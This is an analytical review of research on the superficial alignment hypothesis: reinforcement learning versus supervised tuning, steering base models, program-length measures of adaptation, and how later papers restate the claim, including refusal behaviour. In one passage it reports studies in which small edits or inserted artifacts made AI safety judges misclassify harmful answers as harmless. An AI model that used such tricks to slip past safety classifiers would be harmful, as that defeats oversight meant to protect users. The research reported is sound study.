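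Krishnamurthy's team also tested combinations, and their result conflicts with that of Yuan's team. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the supervised examples had included chains of two. This may be because Yuan's team began with simple combinations, which a model might occasionally get right and be rewarded for, while chains of three to five may have been too hard to start with. Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* supports the Krishnamurthy team's result. In its experiments with short programs that edit grids, models learned to combine operations from supervised tuning. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but could not extend it to greater depth. A handful of examples was enough when they allowed no shortcut, while ten times as many that did allow one had no effect. This supports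 the few-examples claim for a skill that is plainly not a style.

Kong and colleagues concluded that supervised examples supply the component skills mixed together, and that reinforcement learning separates and recombines them. In their experiments, a model learned to use a missing component only when given combinations that contained it. Practising the component in isolation did not help.

So far, reinforcement learning seems unable to teach a model methods whose component skills it lacks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning on programs that simulate bouncing objects solved 60–70% of unseen combinations of features, up from nearly none, but it stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on single mathematical skills, limited gains on combinations, and almost none on problems that needed a new strategy. In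 *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice at building one kind of data structure transferred poorly to a more complex kind that required an extra operation.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the methods it already has, then a base model should reason well when an outside signal triggers each method at the right time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. It sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, it found a vector that induces the behaviour when added to the base model's hidden state.

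The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its internal state determined which vector to apply. The result below shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
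| GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |

Steering closed almost the whole gap on the school problems and about 60% of it on the harder ones. Control experiments suggest that both the vectors and the timing mattered, since steering with randomly chosen categories recovered only 20–28% of the gap and steering with random vectors made the model worse. For models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions, steering recovered only about 11% on average. This fits the distillation result of Yue and colleagues and suggests that the imitating models had learned methods their base models lacked, although the steering paper acknowledges that its vectors may just have been poor for those models.

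The experiment has two weaknesses. The reasoning model runs alongside the base model at every step, so the steered model benefits from a second model that processes the problem and can predict what should come next. The gap that remains after steering is also largest on the hardest problems. On another set of competition problems, steering closed only about half the gap for both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, so something beyond timing may account for the rest.

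### LIMO and s1

Two papers from early 2025 repeated the LIMA experiment for reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 817 carefully chosen problems with long solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) tuned the same model on 1,000 problems, with solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. Both tuned models solved more than half of the AIME24 problems, a strong result for so few examples. *s1* also made its model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop too early.

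Both results depend heavily on the starting model. Even much smaller Qwen2.5 models can produce correct solutions to nearly all of MATH500, as the 96.2% for the 7-billion-parameter base model shows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong reasoning in Qwen2.5 base models even without a structured prompt. *LIMO* tested the starting model's effect most directly by tuning an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, and the older model did far worse. Both papers also started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so neither shows what 1,000 examples would do for a true base model.

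These papers strongly support the few-examples claim for models that already know a lot of mathematics. They also support the strong version, because 1,000 solutions can't contain all the mathematics that AIME requires. They don't support the weak version, because their examples show how to work through a hard problem, including checking and changing course, not just how an answer should look.

### Elicitation and its opponents

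Lambert calls his view the elicitation interpretation of post-training. In his essay on Interconnects, he describes tuning as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model", and he regards the success of reinforcement learning as the best evidence for this. Developers used to teach models mathematics with millions of supervised examples. Now they let a model try its own approaches on a few thousand problems, and it reaches a much higher score. He reasons that so few problems could not teach a model the mathematics from scratch.

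Reinforcement learning can involve a lot of training even with few prompts. A few thousand problems can yield millions of attempts, because the model tries each one many times, and each attempt adds a little information about what works. But the model produces these attempts itself, so what it learns from them must start from something it could already do.

Lambert still rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, for three reasons. First, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its score on chat benchmarks, but these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. He thinks this is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. Second, tuning affects much more than style. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out full chains of reasoning and then score higher on a wide range of other reasoning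 tests. Third, the LIMA paper left casual readers with the wrong lesson about data, since more of it usually helps. He has a similar opinion of *LIMO* but is kinder to *s1*, because it presents a method for getting more out of a model and doesn't claim that a small dataset is enough by itself.

The opposing view is that tuning teaches specific skills. Lambert himself cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset on which supervised tuning kept improving mathematics scores up to 14.3 million examples. The curves that Raghavendra and colleagues measured suggest the same at a smaller scale. Lambert replies that the vast majority of the gain comes early, and that about a million prompts are enough for excellent results in industry. This is a fair point about efficiency, but the small gain at the end could still reflect a new skill.

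The reinforcement learning experiments are a better argument that training teaches new reasoning. Yuan's and Abdulsalam's teams started with models whose training they controlled, and found that the models gained abilities they had never or almost never shown before. Lambert could still call this elicitation, since every ingredient was already there. But if elicitation includes building a procedure that the base model would produce once in ten billion attempts, the word no longer distinguishes drawing out an ability from teaching one. Li and Liu's narrower definition preserves that distinction by setting a sampling budget.

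With that restriction, most of the gain from reinforcement learning in published studies still looks like elicitation, as the strong version predicts. The base model can do the task occasionally, and training makes it do the task nearly every time. Under the weak version, tuning mainly teaches format, so a base model with the right layout should answer about as accurately as the tuned one. But in *Select and Improve*, the copy that knew both methods had already learned the layout from its supervised examples, and reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy from 47% to 96% over all the longer problems. It chose between the methods better and made fewer mistakes in carrying them out.

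The strong version does less well on its demanding reading, which a single new skill would refute. The distilled models and the rewriting experiment provide the best candidates for such a skill. Lambert considers it far more efficient for now to elicit behaviours than to teach them, but he thinks the balance may eventually shift towards teaching.

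## Can the hypothesis be made measurable?

Much of the argument so far has depended on undefined words such as "capability" and "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to replace these words with a length in a February 2026 paper, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. They asked how many bits of instructions someone has to add to a pretrained model before it does a task well. They count the hypothesis as true if a small number of bits is enough for many difficult tasks.

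### Tasks, scores and programs

The definition begins with a task, which has four parts: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring function $\mathcal{S}$ that grades an output given its input. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the scoring function gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. If the problem is how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, "five" scores 1.

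A program $P$ is a string of bits that a computer runs on an input $x$ to produce an output $P(x)$. Its score on a task $T$ is its average grade over the inputs:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[\mathcal{S}(x, P(x))].$$

The program must contain everything it needs apart from the input, so it can't look anything up. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

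$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English as well as do the sums. Now suppose that the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, and that these don't count towards its length. The shortest program under this rule gives the conditional complexity:

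$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information that the model contains about the task. If the shortest program were a billion bits long without the model and 10,000 bits long with it, the model would contain nearly a billion bits of information about the task.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, i.e. if a program of at most $b$ bits can reach the score $\delta$. Their version of the hypothesis is that a pretrained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, for a relatively small $b$ and a relatively high $\delta$. They call this definition informal because they see no principled way to choose $b$ and $\delta$. They instead measure how the score rises as the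 program gets longer.

Task complexity is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million alternating zeros and ones have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself. Task complexity extends this idea from a single string to a whole range of inputs. It also allows for partial success, which matters because 90% accuracy may take far less information than 100%.

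### Why the measurements are only upper bounds

No procedure can compute task complexity in general. Proving that a 4,000-bit program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those never stop running. But any program that works gives an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits.

An upper bound can show that a task is easy for someone who has the model, but not that it is hard, because a long program may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained weights. They say it is unclear whether this means their bounds are tight or only that this method didn't work.

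The bigger gap concerns $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model. The hypothesis requires this number to be high, since it is about *complex* tasks, but the researchers had no good way to estimate it. One bound always holds, because a program can simply include the model:

$$C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta) + O(1),$$

where $K(\theta)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights and $O(1)$ is a constant overhead. For a model with 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, $K(\theta)$ could be as high as about $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, or 64 gigabytes. This says almost nothing about the true complexity of school mathematics. Nobody can therefore measure the information a model contains about a task either, and the claim that the tasks are complex rests on plausibility.

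It is very plausible for mathematics and translation, but less so for instruction following. The researchers also applied their methods to an untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B with random weights. Its best score was only 1.1% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but 26.6% on IFEval, a test of simple checkable instructions, because even a model that knows no English can follow some of them, such as avoiding commas. After pretraining, the best scores were 67.6% on GSM8K and 68.5% on IFEval.

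### Three kinds of short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as their computer and treat all its libraries as part of the machine. A program's length is the size of its script plus any data or weights the script loads. They built three kinds of program, which match three existing arguments for the hypothesis: that a few examples are enough to tune a model, that tuning needs to change only a few weights, and that a good prompt can replace tuning.

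- **Data programs** store training examples. The program tunes the model on them and then uses the tuned model to answer.
- **Adapter programs** store a small set of extra weights, trained in advance, and add them to the model.
- **Prompt programs** store a prompt and put it in front of each question.

The programs store text that the model itself has compressed. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 0.8 takes 0.3 bits and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. This is the pretraining penalty in different units. The same examples therefore make a shorter program for a model that already assigns them high probability. In a data program, the model also learns from each batch of examples before it decodes the next, so later batches take fewer bits.

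Each weight takes 16 bits. The adapters use a method called LoRA, which stores the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A rank-$r$ adapter for a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ weights. If $r$ is 1 and both dimensions are 4,096, that is 8,192 weights, or about 131,000 bits, for just one of the model's hundreds of matrices. The full matrix would take 268 million bits. Adapter programs are therefore much shorter than a new copy of the model, but still long compared with a prompt.

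Only the final program counts towards the length, not the search that produced it. Whatever the search discovered has to fit into the program, so the length still accounts for that information. But the search can use any amount of computation without adding to the length.

### What the programs achieved

The study used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion), all with published weights and training data. In most experiments, the "pretrained" model was the last checkpoint from the first stage of training. The third task was translation from English to French, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

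| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

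Without help, none of the three models reached 30% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the example Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, prompts performed best at the shortest lengths, data programs at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

Each of the two shortest programs is probably mostly Python code. The script for a prompt program is 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, the prompt accounts for only 654 bits. Those bits could still encode a few hundred tokens of worked examples, because the model can predict such text well. For the translation program, the same subtraction leaves 288 bits, or 36 bytes.

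The exact figures therefore don't mean much at this scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to a different computer changes a task's complexity by at most a constant. But the constant can be thousands of bits, which matters a great deal when the total is 4,358 bits, though it would be negligible for a megabyte. A terser programmer or a more convenient library would also have given a different number. The researchers note that someone could abuse the rule on libraries by hiding a whole program in one, but that they did not. It is safer to say that a few hundred bytes were enough than to rely on the figure of 545 bytes.

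Even so, the result for Olmo 3 32B is impressive. The smaller models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, needed much longer programs. With 100,000 bits, they were still far below their best scores on both GSM8K and IFEval. So whether adaptation is "superficial" depends on the model's size as well as the task.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of the two smaller models. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained models, while the pretrained ones had needed millions of bits or more to reach their best scores. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible, and that post-training shortens the program needed to access it.

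The comparison behind this appealing description has several problems. The researchers point out that the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the effect. To separate out this influence, they added results for translation and for e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

The comparison also seems to include more than post-training. If the pretrained checkpoint is again the one from the end of the first stage, what the developers call "mid-training" took place between the two measurements. SmolLM3's mid-training covered 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training. Some of the improvement probably came from mid-training, which many people would count as part of pretraining.

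The 6.2-gigabyte figure for pretrained SmolLM3 is the least informative. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6 gigabytes, so the score levels off when the program is long enough to hold a complete retrained copy of the model. A program of about that length could instead hold the post-trained SmolLM3, ignore the pretrained weights, and score about 82.8%, far above the measured 58.4%.

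The figure is also probably far too high for a score of 58.4%. The compressed GSM8K training data took up about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training, instead of storing the retrained weights, would be over a thousand times shorter and should produce much the same model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier method that compresses a tuning update to one bit per weight, because the dataset is smaller than the compressed update. For SmolLM3, however, their own data programs evidently did not match the stored weights, perhaps because they tried different learning rates for the two.

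The drop from $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits to $10^4$ therefore mostly reflects which programs the researchers tried. The drop for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, from $5 \times 10^6$ bits to $10^4$, is more believable, but both figures are still upper bounds, and the overlap in training data affects the comparison.

### A short program need not be a change of style

There seems to be no published reply to the paper yet, so the objections that follow are this report's own analysis.

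The definition measures program length and has no term for format, so the restated hypothesis can't support the weak version. An instruction to write in lowercase and an instruction to check each sum before going on could take the same number of bits, though the first changes the style and the second changes how often the answer is right. A change purely in format can also need a long program. For example, a publisher's house style with 5,000 arbitrary spelling decisions would need 50,000 bits at 10 bits per decision.

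To test the hypothesis, researchers have to measure how much of a gain in score comes from correcting the format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* does this. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. Correcting the format accounted for 29 points of that gain, or 77%, and the other 8.6 points went beyond it. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the gain was 18.1 points, of which 7.0 were not due to format. This is decent evidence for the weak version in a small model with very light training. Program length could not have shown this, because one stored problem takes the same number of bits however the gain divides.

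A small update to a model is not necessarily a change in style alone. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find extremely small updates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. They fixed a few random directions in which the model's matrices could change, and trained only the numbers that set how far to move in each. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, the model scored 91% on GSM8K. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge for the task and that "only the *style* has to change", for example because the model learns to write longer answers.

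They present this as a theory, and its two parts need different evidence. Twenty-six bytes can't contain much mathematics, so the ability must have come from the model. This supports the strong version for school mathematics, or at least for whatever Qwen had learned by the end of its instruction tuning. But a tiny update could change the style, the method or both. Longer answers may also include more of the working, and in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, writing out the steps quadrupled the score.

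The size of the gain is unclear as well. Morris and colleagues write that the untrained model scored 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. In their table of later experiments, the same model starts at 88.2% and reaches 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, a gain of less than 4 points. The results on harder problems are more convincing. On six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 53.2% with 196 trained parameters and 55.2% with full training.

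The 26 bytes also exclude the code that builds the random directions and applies the update, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues would count as part of the program's length. The scripts in their own study took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits.

### Many tasks, or nearly all knowledge?

The strong version covers *nearly all* of a model's knowledge and skill, while the restated hypothesis requires only that a short program be enough for *many* tasks, with no limit on the number of exceptions. A model that adapts easily to a thousand useful tasks and not at all to a thousand others would satisfy the restated version.

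The measure could in principle get closer to the strong version. For a single task, the share of the necessary information that comes from the model is

$$1 - \frac{C(T_\delta \mid \theta)}{C(T_\delta)}.$$

If a task took a billion bits without the model and a million with it, the model would supply 99.9% of the information. Estimating this share requires a lower bound on $C(T_\delta)$, the number of bits needed without the model, and nobody has one. It also requires a representative sample of tasks, and the study has three main tasks and one extra.

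Of the three claims, the restated hypothesis is closest to the few-examples claim, but it is stated in bits instead of examples. It also allows a separate program for each task, so the total number of bits grows with the number of tasks. If an assistant had to do 100,000 unrelated tasks and each needed its own 4,358 bits, the total would be about 54 megabytes. That is tiny next to a 64-gigabyte model, but too much to call "a rather small set of examples".

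In their lay summary for the conference, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that their result "grounds the intuition that post-training does not add much new information", which goes further than their experiments. A short program that does well on GSM8K is good evidence that the benchmark requires little new information, but it doesn't measure how much information real post-training adds across everything a model does. For SmolLM3, that training drew on about 150 gigabytes of data.

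### Length without computation

The most serious objection is that task complexity measures the length of a program but not how much computation it needs. For example, a program that contains the rules of chess and searches every possible continuation to the end would play perfectly and fit in a few kilobytes, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Because the rules are short, the definition makes perfect chess a simple task even without a pretrained model, although playing well is not simple in any sense a chess player would recognize.

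Data programs raise the same problem on a practical scale, because they run training steps. If 50 examples and a long training run taught a model a new skill, the program would still be short, so the measure doesn't distinguish a model that learns quickly from one that already had the skill.

Reinforcement learning greatly widens the gap between the length of an update and the work needed to find it. Morris and colleagues explain that it gives a model "more data but less information". With four attempts per problem, each marked right or wrong, the reward supplies at most four bits per problem in each pass through the data, although the model may generate thousands of tokens. Their GSM8K runs used about 7,500 problems, three passes and four attempts, or about 90,000 attempted solutions, to find an update of 208 bits. With the same 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and reinforcement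 learning 91%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning does worse because it has to absorb every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* likewise reports that reinforcement learning needs very little adapter capacity, as the team had expected on information-theoretic grounds.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) is an extreme case of this. Its model invents its own problems, solves them, and learns from both, using feedback from an environment and no outside data. Written as a program, this method needs no data file. If the environment is a Python interpreter, it adds nothing to the program's length either, because the interpreter is part of the machine. The whole program is then a script, so anything the model learns from it, however long it trains, would count as something pretraining had made easy to reach.

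Computation doesn't create information, so a defender could reply that whatever the model ends up with must have been in the weights or the program. That is technically right, but the rules of chess contain perfect play in the same sense, and we wouldn't say that someone who has memorized them already has the skill. When Zhou and colleagues wrote that capabilities "are learned" in pretraining, they presumably didn't mean that a model could work them out later given enough time.

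The objection is much weaker for facts. However much computation it uses, a model can only guess which artist had the most streamed song of a year after its training data ends. The program has to supply the answer, which takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives it probability $p$. Description length is therefore a sensible measure of missing knowledge but a poor measure of missing skill.

Computer scientists have long known about this limitation of description length. In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Charles Bennett, a physicist who works on the theory of computation, explains his proposal to measure an object's complexity by its logical depth, the computing time needed to produce it from a near-minimal description. *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* describes logical depth informally as the number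 of steps connecting a thing with its plausible origin. A string of identical digits is shallow because a short program prints it at once, while a table of perfect chess moves is deep because computing it from its short description takes an enormous amount of work.

By this standard, a skill would be superficial if a program that is both short and quick can bring it out of the base model. If the program is short but needs weeks of training, the skill would count as something the model learned, or at least as a borderline case. Researchers would have to report program length and running time separately. Adding the logarithm of the running time to the length, as Leonid Levin proposed for Kolmogorov complexity, wouldn't be enough, because even $10^{18}$ steps would add only about 60 bits.

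On this test, the 4,358-bit program is the study's best evidence for the strong version because, if it is a prompt, it runs no training steps. The 151-kilobyte program may well have trained the model on stored examples, so the 6.2 points it added could come from a skill the model already had or one it learned. The smaller models needed millions of bits to reach their best scores, which leaves much more room for learning.

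## How have later papers restated the hypothesis?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote out their new definition in full, but most authors who cite the hypothesis restate it in a sentence or less. These restatements make different claims, with some keeping both halves of the original and others only one.

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) adapts the hypothesis to how models learn to refuse harmful requests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which questions the use of language models as judges, cites the hypothesis when discussing judges that can be fooled by a change of style.

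The table below quotes ten restatements and compares the claim in each with the claim its authors tested and the claim their conclusion covers. "Both" means the strong and weak versions.

| Restatement | Version stated | Version tested | Version in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: "alignment tuning might simply teach base LLMs to select a subdistribution of data formats" | Weak | Mainly weak | Both |
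| Raghavendra and colleagues: "learned entirely during pre-training"; a few examples "can saturate a model's performance" | Both, and the few-examples claim, in stricter terms than the original | Mainly the few-examples claim | The original hypothesis as a whole |
| Chen and colleagues: "may acquire most of its knowledge and abilities during pre-training"; "alignment primarily involves superficial adjustments" | Both, hedged | Weak, with "superficial" meaning "within reach of the last layer" | Weak: largely true, but not entirely |
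| Lambert on Interconnects: "all we are doing is extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model" | Strong, as elicitation | None; he cites other people's results | Accepts the strong, rejects the weak, and calls the whole wrong |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues: models learn "most of their knowledge" in pretraining and later training "merely surfaces this knowledge" | Strong, with elicitation in place of format | Close to the few-examples claim, measured in bits | The redefined hypothesis |
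| Huang and colleagues: "alignment primarily alters output style rather than core capabilities" | Weak | Neither; they measured safety and sentiment | Neither |
| Li and Kim: "safety alignment teaches the model the correct reasoning direction and a simple refusal mechanism" | A new claim about refusals | The new claim | The new claim |
| *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*: "most of their knowledge and capabilities"; "the stylistic format of their outputs" | Both | Neither | The hypothesis as a whole |
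| Misra and colleagues: "posttraining serves to teach the model correct formatting" | Both | Weak | Weak, for supervised tuning only |
| Laubrock: "post-training mainly teaches it in which format and style to respond" | Both, without "almost" | A consequence he draws from both | The same consequence |

### Testing style and concluding about knowledge

Zhou and colleagues first drew a conclusion about "almost all knowledge" from raters' preferences. Lin and colleagues made a similar inference more carefully. Their introduction presents the hypothesis as a claim about formats alone and notes that direct evidence for it is scarce. They then offer the token-shift test, which mostly measures style, as that evidence. Their abstract reports strong support for the conclusions that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's language style and that the knowledge needed to answer users "predominantly comes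 from the base LLMs themselves".

The second conclusion goes beyond the hypothesis as they had stated it, but it has some support, because the factual words in the answers were mostly at unshifted positions. It is also narrower than the strong version, because it leaves out skills and covers only the knowledge that users' questions call for. Lin and colleagues write that researchers still have to work out which reasoning capabilities come from pretraining and which tuning has to supply.

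*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes the hypothesis as covering a model's knowledge and capabilities, and credits Lin and colleagues with supporting it. It leaves out their caveat that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* also cites evidence about language models that judge whether an answer is safe. In one study, small changes to harmful answers led such judges to misclassify up to 100% of the answers as harmless. In another, irrelevant artifacts inserted into the text misled the judges. The paper concludes that this attention to stylistic markers "supports the superficial alignment hypothesis".

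This is very weak evidence for either version. To learn what tuning taught a judge, researchers would have to compare it with its base model, and neither study, as described there, does so. A judge that relies on style might have learned to do so in pretraining or in tuning, or it might never have learned to recognize harm. The finding shows that the judges are superficial in the everyday sense, but it doesn't show where they got their knowledge.

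### Rejecting the whole over one part

Raghavendra and colleagues state the hypothesis in several ways within a few pages. Their abstract stays close to the original and keeps "almost all". Their introduction attributes to LIMA the idea that tuning is "all about learning the style and format", though Zhou and colleagues wrote "largely about". They then list three claims: that models learn knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, that a few examples "saturate" performance, and that tuning teaches no new capabilities. Later they say the hypothesis's main implication is that "pre-training is all that matters".

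The stricter wording makes the hypothesis much easier to refute. One new fact is enough to refute "entirely", and the news experiment refuted it because Llama 3 8B learned some events from after its training data ended. The experiment doesn't refute "almost entirely", because a hundred news events add a negligible amount to what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, "saturate" rules out any later gain, but "sufficiently tune" does not.

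Part of their case doesn't depend on this, because the steep mathematics curves are a problem for the few-examples claim under either wording. They also credit the hypothesis with a correct prediction, since formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples. In the body of the paper, they suggest the hypothesis may be "limited in scope" to tasks of style and formatting, which is more precise than the abstract's verdict of "at best, an over-simplification". This is also fairly close to the second half of Zhou and colleagues' definition, which is about the formats a model uses with users.

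Lambert also calls the whole hypothesis wrong, although he rejects only the weak version. He doesn't think tuning supplies much of a model's knowledge and skill, though a reader who knows only his verdict would probably assume he does.

His essay on Interconnects also overstates the certainty of its source. He writes that Raghavendra's team made it "clear that you can teach new skills to models in post-training", but the team had left open the possibility that the models only learned to apply reasoning they already had.

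Supporters have tended to defend a looser claim than the original, while critics have tended to attack a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", but Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* all write "most". If a model had learned 60% of its knowledge in pretraining, "most" would be true but "almost entirely" would clearly be false.

### From "can" to "does"

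Zhou and colleagues wrote that alignment "can be a simple process" but dropped the "can" when they defined the hypothesis, and several later papers do the same. Lin and colleagues showed that a prompt can make a base model behave much like a tuned one, and wrote of the "superficial nature of alignment tuning". But getting similar behavior from a prompt doesn't show how tuning produces that behavior.

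Chen and colleagues complain that earlier support for the hypothesis was indirect and rested on the reasoning that "because alignment can be achieved through superficial methods, it is hypothesized to be superficial". They instead measured how much of the tuned model's improvement a new last layer could recover. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it still measures what a simple change can do.

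They also ask whether alignment is "purely" superficial and answer that it isn't. Whether this counts against Zhou and colleagues depends on which sentence we read. In their definition, Zhou and colleagues state without qualification that alignment teaches formats, and they mention nothing else that it teaches. In their corollary, they claim only that alignment is "largely about learning style", which fits rather well with a result in which superficial changes recover more than half of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in safety.

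Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the hypothesis so that it is again about what is possible, not what developers' tuning does. Their definition requires only that some short program brings a pretrained model to a high score. This is an improvement, because a prompt, a small adapter or a few examples then counts as direct evidence. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that post-training "merely surfaces" knowledge. That is a claim about what ordinary tuning does, and their short programs can't establish it.

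### From chat tuning to all post-training

Many later authors write "post-training" where Zhou and colleagues wrote "alignment". Since 2025, "post-training" has usually included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the change of term can broaden the hypothesis even when the rest of its wording stays the same.

The first half of the definition, that a model learns its capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, applies to all later training. If it is true, no later stage can supply many capabilities, so a long run of reinforcement learning is a fair test of the strong version. The same run is a much less fair test of the weak version. The second half of the definition concerns the formats a model should use "when interacting with users", and solving competition problems for a reward is not obviously interacting with users.

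Lambert openly widens the scope of the hypothesis. He notes that Zhou and colleagues wrote about alignment and style, the focus of academic work at the time, and argues that post-training has "far outgrown" that focus. His objection then amounts to saying that the weak version is out of date, which is easier to accept than his claim that it is wrong.

Misra and colleagues restate the hypothesis for all "posttraining" and describe their results as extending it. In their account, supervised tuning needs only minimal examples to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. If so, post-training does more than teach "correct formatting", and the weak version can hold only for the supervised stage. Even there it is doubtful, because their corrupted solutions lowered accuracy despite having the right layout.

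The newer word, "post-training", doesn't always mean a wider claim. Laubrock uses the term throughout, but he explains it as supervised tuning followed by training on human or AI preferences, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues had in mind. He adds that if the hypothesis is correct, tuning should leave a model's internal representations largely intact and change how the model turns them into an answer.

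This prediction is sensible but does not strictly follow, because a model could learn a new method that uses its old representations, or a new style that changes them. Laubrock limits his support for the hypothesis to the representation of the text, and one of his experiments shows that the accuracy of a model's answers can change even when that representation changes little. He added 2,000 news texts, each labelled as human or AI writing, to the tuning data. This barely affected the representation, but it improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages and made it rank chat messages the wrong way round.

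### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim narrowed the hypothesis from assistants in general to refusals. They start with a model that can already fulfil malicious requests, and hypothesize that safety tuning teaches it to choose correctly between fulfilling a request and refusing it (the "reasoning direction") and gives it a simple refusal mechanism with a few fallback phrasings.

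They narrow the question because, when an ordinary assistant gives a poor answer, it is hard to tell whether pretraining failed to supply the knowledge or tuning failed to bring it out. If a model is known to be capable of giving a harmful answer, its failure to refuse can only be a failure of safety tuning. However, this makes the strong version an assumption of their hypothesis, at least for harmful knowledge, so their experiments can't provide evidence for that version.

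The main experiment compared a model's hidden states for three inputs: a malicious request alone, the request followed by the opening of a refusal, and the request followed by the opening of a compliant answer. In safety-tuned models, the request alone was closer to the version with a refusal in every block of the network, including the early ones. In models without safety tuning, it was closer to the version with a compliant answer.

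This is decent evidence that safety tuning changes a decision as well as its wording. But the evidence fits the word "superficial" badly, and Li and Kim write that safety tuning seems to be "fundamentally reshaping" how the model decides. They also acknowledge that the probe doesn't capture everything that tuning changes.

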